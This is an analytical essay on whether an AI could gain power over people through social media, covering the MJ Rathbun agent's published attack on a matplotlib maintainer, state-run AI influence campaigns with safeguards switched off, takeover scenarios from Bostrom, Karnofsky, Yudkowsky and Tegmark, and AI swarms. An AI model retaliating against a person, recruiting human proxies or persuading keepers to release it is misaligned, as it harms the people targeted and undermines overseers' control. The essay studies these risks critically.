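# Whether an AI could gain power over people through social media, and how engagement-driven platforms could help it

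## What influence through social media consists of

An AI system with an internet connection but no body needs people to carry parcels, cast votes or unlock doors for it, unless it controls a machine that can. Some writers on AI risk think this is a small obstacle. They argue that a system that could persuade enough people to act for it would have power in the physical world without weapons or robots, and that social media would supply the audience. Others think the obstacle is large. Judging between these views requires knowing what such a system could get people to do, and through which steps.

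To gain power over people through social media, an AI would need influence, meaning a lasting ability to change what people believe or do. A hoax that sends a crowd to the wrong address changes what people do for an afternoon. Whoever runs an account that half a million people trust, and will still trust next month, can influence them repeatedly, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by power.

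### From an account to lasting influence

Six things have to go right for an AI to get there.

1. Access: the AI has accounts from which it can post, write to people or pay them.
2. Attention: people see what it posts.
3. Acceptance: some of them believe the message, or at least go along with it.
4. Sharing: some pass it on to people the AI could not reach itself.
5. Action: someone does what the message was for, such as voting, paying, resigning or handing over a password.
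6. Lasting influence: the effect survives long enough for the AI to draw on it again.

A small case from February 2026 included most of these links before the chain broke. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library that programmers use to draw charts. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh saying that matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month and that a human who understands the change must stand behind any new code. An AI called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the project, and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. The programmer Willison (2026) recounted that the AI replied with a link to a blog post it had written, accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping and of a prejudice that was hurting the project.

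The AI had access from the start, through a website and an account on GitHub, where programmers share code. It got attention within days, along with press coverage. Acceptance was partial. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the AI's side, mostly where someone had shared a direct link to its post and readers had not seen his account or the full discussion. That estimate is weak evidence, because it is the impression of someone with a stake in the dispute and covers only some comment threads. Strangers also give up nothing by taking sides in a comment. The maintainers did not take the code, and the person whose decision mattered did not change his mind. *WTF*, a report by the German technology site heise, quotes a second post from a day later in which the AI conceded "I crossed a line" and promised an apology.

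An attempt fails if any link fails, so the whole is harder than any single part. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt has a four in five chance at each link and that the links are independent. All six then hold about one time in four (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26). At one in five per link, the attempt succeeds about once in 16,000. Software can easily make many attempts, though, and a system that tried 100,000 times would succeed about six times on average. Volume can make up for poor odds unless the odds at some link are zero or the attempts fail together, as they do when a platform finds one fake account and deletes the whole network.

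How much of the chain an attempt needs depends on its goal. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Russian operations now try to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, whom Jackson interviewed, had tracked fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. A search shows that a story has caught someone's attention, even if that person doesn't believe it. Attention is enough for a campaign meant only to get a subject discussed, but an AI that needed someone to unlock a door would also need that person to believe what it told them.

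Other campaigns stall much earlier. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed organisation, had people run fake accounts on Twitter. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper does not call the operation a complete failure, since the operation also aimed to sow uncertainty and distrust.

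### Persuasion, engagement and related terms

Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or actions through messages, whether fairly or unfairly. For example, a post might persuade a reader to sign a petition. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. The post would be manipulative if it came from an account posing as the reader's neighbour, even if everything it said about the petition were true.

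Engagement means the measurable reactions to a post, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. An angry reply counts as engagement just as a like does. An engagement-ranked feed orders posts by how strongly the platform predicts each user will react to them, so someone who often argues under posts about parking will soon see more of them. Amplification is the extra reach a message gains because a ranking system or other people pass it on. If an account has 50 followers and 50,000 people see its post, nearly all of those views came from amplification. Schroeder and colleagues describe one way to abuse this, in which networks of fake accounts post often and inflate engagement so that the ranking system will show their material to more people.

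MJ Rathbun was an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, such as opening an account, writing posts for it and answering replies. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. For instance, a government might run accounts in the names of invented citizens of another country. Shambaugh, in a passage that Willison quotes, called the attack on him an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". That stretches the term a little, since the target was one volunteer and swaying the public was only a way to put pressure on him.

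### Where the aim comes from

Influence through social media can come from an AI pursuing its own aims or from a person or state using AI, and it can also arise without anyone planning it. People often confuse these three situations, which can look identical from outside because a reader sees only an account and its posts.

Iran is the clearest recent example of a state using AI to influence people through social media. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in a New York Times investigation, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built AI agents on freely downloadable Chinese models and deployed hundreds of them. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok on their own and filled them with false posts. A reprint of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026),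 adds that the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary people in large American cities, tagged journalists and politicians in their comments, and drew nearly 80,000 followers. The reporting relies largely on unnamed US officials and security researchers, who said the agents handled every stage of a campaign but also called the campaigns crude.

The agents were autonomous only in carrying out the campaigns. Iran chose to target Americans, and in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from opening fake accounts. The campaigns are good evidence that agents can do the work of an influence operation, but they are no evidence that a model would start one unasked.

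It is harder to say whose aim was behind MJ Rathbun's attack. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives each agent a "soul document", a text file that sets its personality and that the agent can rewrite. Shambaugh thought a person might have ordered the attack, or written into the file that the agent should retaliate against anyone who crossed it. He thought the behaviour might also have grown out of bland default lines about being helpful, having opinions and being resourceful, once the agent had processed the rejection as an attack on its purpose. Nobody had claimed the agent when he wrote, but its operator came forward later.

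Shambaugh thought it hardly mattered whether a person had ordered the attack or the agent had arrived at it unprompted, because agents that nobody can trace threaten people's reputations either way. A reader replied under the post that it mattered a great deal, and suspected a human who wanted to punish someone for slighting the program. Shambaugh may well be right as far as victims are concerned, but the difference matters to whether an AI could gain power. If a person gave the order, the affair is harassment with a new tool, and stopping that person stops it. If the agent arrived at the attack unprompted, it could do so again under an owner who never wanted it to. Even then, its aim would only have been to get some code accepted.

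The same affair included a case of influence that nobody seems to have planned. Ars Technica, a respected technology news site, covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written, then admitted that AI had fabricated them. For a while, its readers had a false picture of what he thought. A feed could also influence people without anyone planning it, and on a far larger scale, if its ranking system learned to show more posts that make people angry because those posts hold their attention.

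The situations can also mix. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video appeared accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. Somebody planned the video, but presumably nobody at Google or Microsoft planned the repetition, which may have made the story more credible than any post could.

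### What AI agents can do online in late 2026

Agents that act through a person's own accounts are now a consumer product. OpenAI launched its version, Dots, on September 29, 2026. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch page, describes an agent that runs on the company's GPT-6 Astra model, has its own cloud computer, works around the clock and connects to more than 4,000 apps. On December 2 the company opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month; until then most individual users had needed a $100 plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user has connected. Dots competes with Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests, among other uses, having a Dot build a website and a launch video for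 a small business and then keep looking for potential customers. This work is already close to persuasion, though of a harmless kind.

These products need a person's approval for certain actions. A Dot fills in saved passwords only with permission, and the user approves every purchase, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. But people who run their own agents can leave out such checks. Anyone can run a downloadable model on private hardware, and *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* notes that no company can then shut it down. The article also quotes an August report in which Meta described AI within automated systems that "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention".

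AI also helps with planning. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns.

Gaining access is the link least in doubt. Keeping it is less certain; Jackson and Hendrix mention that X took down a network of 200,000 accounts. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found in *Cheap Tricks*, a report from the network-analysis firm Graphika, that AI had increased the speed and scale at which influence campaigns produce material. DiResta treats it as an open question whether this material sways anyone.

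### Three positions

Most of the disagreement is therefore about the later links. One view is that a capable enough AI with aims of its own could gain power, even without a body, by persuading people to act for it. A second is that human operators using AI swarms (many AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities and coordinate toward one goal) can do the damage with the help of platforms that reward engagement. This would not require a scheming AI, meaning one that hides its aims from the people who run it. A third view is that human decisions still limit this influence, because people choose what to attend to, whom to trust, what to pass on and whether to act, even when they are flooded with easily produced messages.

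## The case that an AI could gain power by persuading people

A president who orders a blockade relies on officers to pass the order down and sailors to carry it out. If enough of them refused, there would be no blockade. Almost all power over large numbers of people depends on others' obedience in this way, which is why some writers think an AI without a body could have it.

1. People exercise power mostly through other people, who carry out what they decide.
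2. Language is enough to recruit those other people.
3. An AI may come to use language better and faster than any person, and in far more conversations at once.
4. So an AI could gain power without weapons of its own.

It is almost a truism that people rule through other people, but it is less obvious that language is enough to recruit them, since a recruiter's words often work because they are backed by a salary or the threat of prison. Defenders of the argument answer that an AI can also offer money or make threats in a message. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists manipulation, deception, blackmail and sincere promises among the ways an AI could find allies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. Persuasion here includes bribery and blackmail as well as debate, so doubts that speech alone could turn a sensible adult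 into a servant address only part of the argument.

The claim about an AI's command of language covers speed, the number of conversations it can hold, and quality. The first two are hardly in dispute, because a chatbot already talks to many people at once. Quality is a question for experiments, and *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) summarises some in which AI has already been more persuasive than expert humans in text.

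Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 someone trains an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, that training it takes 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The calculations used in training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computers that trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky uses this rough estimate to argue that AIs could rival humanity in numbers and resources. If each copy also held fifteen half-hour conversations a day, together they would hold 4.5 billion, enough to reach most of the world's adults daily, assuming those adults were willing to talk.

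### What an AI would want recruits for

The best-known versions of the argument differ over what an AI would do with the people it persuaded. In most of them, the AI uses persuasion to get something else, usually machines or weapons, that gives it power.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the pattern for this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which names six kinds of skill that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. One is "social manipulation", which covers modelling people's psychology as well as rhetoric. (The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technological research and earning money.) An AI could use social manipulation to recruit supporters, to talk its keepers into releasing it, or to get a state to adopt some policy. Bostrom calls such a skill a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of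 the rest of civilisation, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter. For persuasion, the AI would have to be substantially better than all the world's advertisers, preachers and party strategists working together.

In Bostrom's scenario, the AI persuades people in secret while it prepares to act openly. If its makers have shut it in an isolated computer, it may talk them into giving it an internet connection. Once online, it may persuade people to act as its "legs and hands". When it is strong enough to act openly, it uses weapons and factories it has built. Mass political influence, which most people picture when they worry about AI and social media, is a minor part of his account. Bostrom mentions that an AI might instead hijack politics or bias the information people receive, but he thinks this could be needlessly slow compared with building its own machines.

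Karnofsky's argument relies on the number of AIs and does not assume that they have superhuman skill. People could switch off the servers the AIs run on, but human allies get around this by renting servers and buying property in their own names. The authorities have little reason to look at this base because, on paper, it belongs to ordinary people. From there the AIs earn money, recruit more allies and develop weapons. By defeat, Karnofsky means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, not that they "subtly manipulate us". He adds that if propaganda and misinformation were among the biggest dangers from AI, he would probably still be working on helping people in poor countries.

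In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) answer the objection that an AI has no hands with "humans have hands". They say an AI could simply pay people to act for it, and point to an AI account on X that had already received $50,000 in Bitcoin from a billionaire. They expect the paid work to be modest. An AI that understood biology well enough could order custom DNA from laboratories that sell it by post, and would then need someone to mix some vials. Yudkowsky and Soares also wonder whether an AI could find "reasoning illusions", tricks that reliably make people draw a false conclusion, as an optical illusion makes them see a false shape. They say they don't know whether such illusions exist and that their argument doesn't depend on them.

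The book's online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, compares the AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison is apt in that both must act through other people, but a boss who goes to prison already has a gang whose members know what happens to those who disobey. An AI would have to build that kind of loyalty or fear from nothing, or keep paying people. Lawfare's review of the book says Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with those of its makers) would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

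The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks an AI could gain power through language alone. In *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, a talk to a science conference, Harari (2023) called language the operating system of every human culture, because laws, money and gods exist only through the stories people tell and believe about them. He pointed out that more than 90 percent of the world's money is information passing between computers, not banknotes. An AI that became the best storyteller would hold what he called the master key to every institution "from banks to temples". It would not need killer robots, since "it can get humans to pull the trigger if it really needs to".

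He also thought the competition for people's attention on social media was becoming a competition for intimacy with them. A chatbot can befriend people, learn what moves each of them and adjust what it tells them. This adds to the argument because people give more weight to a friend's advice than to a stranger's post. It also makes the public feed less important, since the friendship happens in private.

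The comparison with an operating system is flawed because nobody can rewrite money the way someone with access to a computer can rewrite its operating system. A dollar buys bread because the baker expects other people to accept it, and a storyteller who convinced one baker otherwise would only leave that baker short of dollars. To change such a convention, an AI would have to persuade a great many people at about the same time, each of whom has good reason to keep doing what the others do. Harari's own examples of capable storytellers, Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff, raised billions with stories, but all three went to prison because their stories could be checked against accounts and blood tests.

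### A takeover step by step

The MIT professor Max Tegmark describes how persuasion would lead to political power in more detail than these other writers, in the tale that opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Nautilus published an excerpt as *The Last Invention of Man*. In the tale, the Omegas, a secretive team inside a technology company, build an AI called Prometheus and are running the world within a few years. The table follows the tale in order and shows where it depends on people.

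| Step | What Prometheus does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Redesigns itself over a single day until it far outperforms earlier versions | The Omegas build it, house it and keep it off the internet |
| First money | Writes software that does small jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for piecework | The Omegas open thousands of accounts under invented names and rent computers; customers pay, unaware |
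| Media company | Makes animated series that bring in over $100 million a day after three months | The Omegas buy advertising and set up shell companies; hired staff do the marketing; viewers pay 49 cents an episode |
| Technology | Designs data centres and writes research reports | Engineers test and build the inventions; lawyers hide who owns the firms |
| Trusted news | Finds stories by monitoring the internet and advises on whom to bribe | Journalists investigate; rival owners sell their channels; officials take the bribes |
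| Persuasion | Designs courses and sequences of videos, each of which shifts a viewer's opinion a little | Teachers use the courses; audiences keep watching |
| Elections | Selects and grooms candidates | Candidates stand; voters elect them by landslides |
| World government | Plans the projects of a global charitable alliance that outgrows the states | Staff run the projects; coups and uprisings remove the rulers who hold out |

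Every step needs people, and almost none of them know whom they are working for. The engineers, for example, think the research reports come from colleagues at other sites. Writers on this subject use the term "human proxies" for people who act in the world on an AI's behalf, knowingly or not. The tale makes it plausible that most proxies could be unaware they are working for an AI, since an engineer with a good salary and an interesting problem has little reason to ask who wrote the report.

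Only the Omegas know everything, and they make the decisions. They choose the markets, sign the contracts and keep Prometheus locked up throughout. They give up a plan to sell computer games, which might have earned them $10 billion, because the software could let Prometheus escape onto the internet. Tegmark's story is therefore about a small group of people who take over the world with an AI's help. For it to be about an AI acting on its own aims, Prometheus would have to deceive the Omegas or be able to do their work without them. AI agents can now do part of that work, such as opening accounts and posting from them, but hiring a staff and hiding the ownership of dozens of companies for years are much harder.

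The Omegas also start using their channels to push opinions only after about two years in business, when they are already enormously rich. By then they have earned people's trust with accurate reporting, under the private motto "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth". Their seven-point political programme includes democracy, tax cuts, free trade and lower military spending, and most of the points weaken governments. People vote for it largely because their lives are getting better. In the tale, the poorer half of humanity had been earning only about 4 percent of the world's income, so the Omegas could win its votes by sharing a modest part of their profits. This is closer to buying support than to persuading people, although the voters never learn who is buying their support or what the buyer wants.

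Social media hardly appears. The Omegas own their channels, so they don't depend on anyone else's ranking system to reach people. The closest they come to a social media campaign is considering having Prometheus pose as human fans to promote the computer games, but they drop that idea along with the games.

The tale is weak evidence because Tegmark can simply decide that things work. No rival has a comparable AI, no lawyer talks to a newspaper, and the powerful people who resist are "strikingly ineffective". But the tale does show how much has to be in place before persuasion can succeed politically: money, organisations, a product people like and years of earned trust. An AI that was only good at talking would lack most of these.

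### Whether a small advantage would be enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that an AI would not need the immense superiority that Bostrom imagined. The post grew out of an argument between its author and a friend, who held that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient market, other traders have already taken the easy bargains. The friend thought that easy routes to power disappear in the same way, because people notice new tricks and adapt to them, and that a society, unlike a computer, is not hacked suddenly.

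The author replied by pointing to Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte and saying, "if he could do it so can an ASI!" (An ASI is an artificial superintelligence.) These men took over nations by getting followers. Human ability was evidently enough, so an AI with slightly more of it could choose an ambitious person, or better, several, and help them rise. The author claims only that this route exists and doesn't expect an AI to take it, because it would probably have faster ones.

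One objection is that the dictators never had full control, because they depended on generals, party bosses and industrialists and had to keep them satisfied. The author answers that the dictators still had enough control. Stalin could not do whatever he liked, but he could order his subjects to build an atomic bomb, and they built one. An AI that could have factories and weapons built on that scale could then make itself independent of people. The author adds that AI surveillance would help a future dictator deal with disloyal subordinates.

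This answers the objection as stated. A ruler constrained by allies can still do terrible things, and an AI that wanted factories would not care whether its dictator had to keep the generals happy. But this answer overlooks that the AI would only be the dictator's backer, one step further from the generals, and backers have a poor record of controlling the people they help into power. In January 1933 the conservative politician Franz von Papen helped make Hitler chancellor, believing he could control him. Within two years Papen was out of the government. Once in power, a proxy has an army and much less need of advice. The AI might keep its hold if the new ruler depended on it every day, for instance to run the surveillance. But the ruler would also know exactly what the AI can do, and might order new security measures against it.

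Another objection is that dictators were lucky. Lenin spent years failing until a war gave him his opening. The author replies that an AI can also fail for years and wait, that a clever agitator can help to make a stable society unstable, and that AI itself may bring on a crisis by putting people out of work. Dictators also wanted power unusually badly, and both Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years beforehand, which suggests that they were steering towards it. (The author concedes that Bonaparte looks more like an opportunist.)

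I'd be wrong to call that last piece of reasoning worthless, but it shows less than the author needs.

The ambition of dictators shows that ambition helps people gain power, but not that ambitious people are likely to succeed. The author grants that most people with such ambitions fail.

The portfolio is supposed to deal with this, since many attempts can make up for poor odds. But each proxy might also talk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI backs 1,000 proxies and each has an independent one in 100 chance of exposing the scheme. The chance that all 1,000 keep quiet is then about one in 23,000. An AI could reduce the danger by keeping its proxies from knowing about one another, or that they were dealing with an AI. Exposure might also not matter much if nobody acted on it. Still, the friend's point about society pushing back is strongest here, because the more people an AI tries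 to use, the more chances others have to notice.

AI also may not gain even a modest lead in the kind of persuasion that builds a following. One commenter on the post suggested that evolution has selected for persuasive ability in humans for a very long time, because it affected who had children, but has not done so to a comparable degree for mathematical ability. On that view, AI should surpass people at mathematics long before it surpasses them at winning followers. The same commenter noted, as evidence against this view, that AI already writes good legal arguments. Others replied that structured argument is a different skill from whatever Charles Manson used on his cult, which included drugs and power games. An AI that wins debates in experiments has therefore shown only one of the abilities a cult leader needs.

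### How many people an AI would need

How many people an AI would need to recruit depends on its plan. Bostrom thought "a single pair of helping human hands" would probably be enough for a superintelligence to finish its preparations. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Karnofsky describes a single escaped AI that starts with a few allies, whose activity might look like people renting servers to trade on the markets. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* considers just one person, the head of an AI company, through whom an AI could reach almost a billion users and put hidden flaws into software worldwide. At the other extreme, Tegmark's Omegas need most of the world's voters.

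An AI's average persuasiveness matters much less if its plan needs only a few people. Suppose that one person in a million would mix the vials if a stranger online asked in the right way. A message that reached 100 million people would reach about 100 who would do it. The AI would then be using social media to search for unusual people, and we could learn little about the danger from a study that found almost no effect on the average user. This seems to me the strongest form of the case, and it also depends the most on platforms' wide reach.

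But a plan can work with only a few people if the AI supplies everything else. Someone who mixes vials is useful to an AI that has already designed what goes into them. In that case, the AI's power comes from its knowledge of biology, and persuasion is a small last step. A handful of recruits could also do great harm without giving the AI lasting power over anyone. To govern a country, an AI would need millions of people to keep working, paying taxes and obeying, unless it had machines to replace them.

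Another reader of the post pressed this point, asking what an AI would do with its power if it still needed people to run civilisation, and how the result would differ from a company head imposing a set of values on everyone. Someone answered that the AI would convince people that it was safe, speed up robot production and take over once the robots could do the work. That plan again needs broad acceptance, but perhaps not much persuasion. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Elon Musk already talks of building hundreds of millions of robots and having AIs steer them, so an AI that wanted robots might only have to avoid giving anyone a reason to stop building them.

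### From persuading people to controlling them

The argument goes from persuasion to control, which is a stronger form of influence. An AI's posts might convince a woman to oppose a new tax, but the AI could not count on her to oppose the next one, give up her job for the cause or keep quiet when a journalist calls. Control would mean that she did such things reliably, even when they were against her interests or other people urged her not to. Harari's remark about pulling the trigger does not address this difference. The prophets and politicians he mentions did reshape societies with words, but the successful ones usually also had churches, parties or police to keep people obedient afterwards.

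A large gain in intelligence does not necessarily bring an equally large gain in power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes this objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had brought no such dominance. Bostrom might be right that a superintelligence would stand to people as people stand to mice, but Davis asked what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse.

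An AI that was merely a better adviser would be in much the same position as a government minister's scientific advisers. They know far more about their subject than the minister does, and often exaggerate its importance. They have influence, sometimes a great deal, but they don't run the country. The minister also hears from other advisers who want other things, and from colleagues, journalists and voters.

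The comparison fails if the other advisers are AIs too. Suppose the minister, the opposition, the journalists and most of the voters all consult copies of the same system, and the copies pursue the same goal. Then a minister who asks for a second opinion will get the same advice again. Karnofsky's scenario assumes that AIs across the world, including those people use for help, coordinate against humans. He says that a balance of power between companies or governments would then offer little protection. He states the assumption as a premise and leaves the reasons for later posts. If AIs built by rival firms and working for rival users did not join in, each would warn people about the others.

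## The case that no scheming AI is needed

AIs that compete with one another could still end up shaping what most people believe. Suppose two candidates for mayor each buy software that drafts messages, tests them on a few voters and sends everyone else the versions that worked. Neither can stop using it without giving the other an advantage. After several elections, voters' beliefs depend more on which messages tested well and less on what is happening in the town. The software had no aim of its own, and neither candidate wanted this outcome. Companies competing for customers and states competing for allies have the same reason to use whatever persuades.

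This case assumes much less than the one about an AI that wants power. Its proponents only have to show that persuasive AI is profitable and that it improves faster than people's defences against it, not that an AI would deceive its makers or recruit helpers. But the conclusion is also weaker, because people could lose control over what they believe without any AI gaining power over them.

### Persuasion tools and people's defences

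In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who researches AI risk, described how this might happen in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, an essay he labelled as speculation. Most of the tools he had in mind already existed in a weak form. Analysers work out which message suits which audience, as campaigns do with focus groups. Feeders choose what people see, as search engines and social media do. Chatbots talk to the person directly, while coaches follow a conversation and advise a human persuader on what to say next. (He also imagined drugs that make people more suggestible, and inputs that would make an AI switch sides.)

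Defences also improve as people learn to recognise propagandists' tricks. Kokotajlo thought it unclear whether persuasion or defences had improved more so far. He expected persuasion to improve faster in future because it benefits directly from data and AI, which were both progressing quickly. Propagandists used to get slow and unreliable signals about what worked. A tool with access to millions of conversations could learn which remarks, in which order, change the minds of a particular kind of person, and could keep improving with each attempt. Language models had also made it easy to estimate a user's ideology, so developers could train a system to change it. Since a tool could do all this without matching people at most other tasks, he thought persuasion might overtake defences before more general AI arrived.

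These are good reasons to expect better persuasion, but weaker reasons to expect defences to fall behind, since the same data and models could help warn people. The persuader does have the clear advantage of learning quickly whether it has succeeded, because people click, pay or sign. Someone who comes to believe a falsehood may never find out that it is false, so defenders learn from far fewer of their failures.

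Kokotajlo argued that even small improvements would matter, such as a tool that made an idea spread 10% better. Suppose each new believer normally convinces one other person, so an idea gains the same number of believers in every round. If each convinces 1.1 people on average instead, after twenty rounds the idea is gaining nearly seven times as many believers per round as it did at the start. The growth would slow once rival ideas had the same tool, or once most of the people open to the idea had heard it.

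He worried most about ideologies. Their followers could use the tools to win over outsiders and keep existing members loyal. Large movements would have more money and data to improve their tools, so he expected fewer, stronger ideologies. A society divided among them would be worse at working out what is true and agreeing on what to do about it, including about AI. Well before any AI took over, it could already be too late to reduce the risk from AI.

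Kokotajlo thought the tools would probably improve slowly, defences would improve too, and shared judgment would get worse, though not massively. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### Whether this would be a takeover

The essay's subtitle was a question about "AI takeover without takeoff or agency", meaning a takeover with no sudden jump in AI's abilities and no AI pursuing goals. One reader objected that people don't normally use "takeover" for the effects the essay described. To this reader, the effects looked more like a way for some humans to concentrate power, or a condition that would make other disasters more likely. The reader also couldn't see why a system without goals would take over anything.

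Kokotajlo conceded that the subtitle was a mistake but defended the idea behind it. In his first example, a very persuasive AI gets people to turn the world's resources into paperclips. People do the work, so an onlooker would see one group of humans conquering the rest. He thought it would still be fair to call this an AI takeover. In his second example, the AI has no goals and argues for whatever its user types in. Some people ask it, as a joke, to persuade them to make paperclips. Once persuaded, they keep using it on themselves and others, and the world ends up much as it does in the first example.

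He called the paperclip version of this very unrealistic. But he thought that many people would use such tools on themselves to strengthen their existing beliefs, and that nobody's beliefs are entirely true or good. Another reader replied that competition between persuaders favours values people already find attractive, so nobody could spread anything as odd as making paperclips. Kokotajlo agreed about the paperclips but saw no reason why the most attractive ideas should also be good.

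The objection is right about who would hold power. In the realistic version, a movement's leaders decide what the tool argues for, and they could change their minds and have it argue for something else. They would lose that freedom only if the tool had persuaded them too, because then nobody would be left who wanted to change course. "Takeover" is a strange word for this, but the result could be as hard to reverse as a takeover by an AI.

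### How beliefs could drift without a plan

Persuasion usually implies intent. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) drops this condition for AI because systems can change people's beliefs when nobody meant them to. For example, in 2022 Google asked its engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that it was sentient, which Google had never intended.

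Burtell and Woodside describe a way that many such effects could add up to a loss of human control. If machines did most of a society's persuading, people's beliefs would come to resemble the machines' output. Those beliefs would then depend either on the few people who run the systems or on whatever the systems are rewarded for, such as making customers profitable and easy to predict. The market would correct only part of this, because a company loses users if its AI states obvious falsehoods but has much less reason to remove plausible ones that users are unlikely to catch.

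This would do the most damage if the AIs were all biased in the same direction, like the minister's advisers who were copies of one system. AIs can share a bias without sharing a goal, because they learned from similar material.

Chen, Liu and colleagues observed this on a small scale in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026). They put people and AI agents in groups and paired the members at random for 40 rounds. In each round, both members of a pair described the same abstract shape, then saw the other's description and a score for how similar the two were. Nobody told the agents to persuade anyone, but when they made up a third of a group, they contributed 60.7% of the words in its final shared vocabulary. Agreement was weaker in these groups than among people alone. When agents made up three quarters of a group, agreement was strong, but it had formed around the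 agents' way of describing things. Groups with few agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups made up mostly of agents used "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

Chen and colleagues explain the result by noting that the agents ran on the same model. Their descriptions therefore resembled one another from the start and changed less from round to round, so the people did more of the adapting. When agents were only an eighth of the group, people led and the agents helped them to agree. The experiment is good evidence that AI can influence a group without anyone intending it, but weak evidence about politics or religion, because people defend their convictions much harder than they defend a name for a shape.

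In a related argument about culture as a whole, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. A song or a creed has survived only if people cared to pass it on. A creed that told its followers to stop eating would soon have no followers to spread it. If AIs wrote most of the stories, chose which ones to show and discussed them with one another, ideas that harm people could keep spreading. People would still have influence through votes and purchases, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that influence to weaken too as AI replaces human work and thought.

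*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because chip factories and data centres depend on reliable electricity, enforceable contracts and competent governments. If a society's shared judgment deteriorated badly enough, it might also fail to build the next generation of AI.

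### AI swarms

The candidates' software in the example only wrote messages, but a swarm would also create the appearance of a crowd that agrees with those messages. In a January 2026 paper in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate toward shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions as they go, work with little human oversight, and can operate across several platforms. Bostrom is one of the paper's 22 authors, but the danger it describes comes mainly from people who deploy AI and doesn't require a superintelligence.

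The paper lists five advances that would let swarms do what earlier influence operations could not.

| Advance | What a swarm could do with it | What held earlier operations back |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid coordination | One operator runs thousands of personas, which adapt locally and synchronise from time to time | Accounts followed rigid scripts and schedules |
| Mapping of social networks | Agents find vulnerable communities and adjust their appeals to local beliefs | Networks of bots aimed less precisely |
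| Human-like behaviour | Varied slang, faces and posting times hide the coordination | Detectors caught accounts that behaved too much alike |
| Self-optimisation | Agents test huge numbers of small variations and copy the winners | People ran fewer tests, and ran them slowly |
| Constant presence | Accounts live in a community for a long time and gradually shift how it talks | Operations were short-lived |

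Much of this is projection, although cruder agent-run campaigns already exist.

A swarm would change minds mainly through synthetic consensus, a false impression of wide agreement created by accounts that only seem independent. An operator might post the same claim in a gardening group, a parents' forum and a page for veterans, each time in the group's own style, and use other accounts to like the posts. Someone who belongs to two of the groups would then see people who seem to have little in common reach the same conclusion. If that person repeats the claim, the apparent agreement then includes a real person.

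### Why many weak messages could persuade

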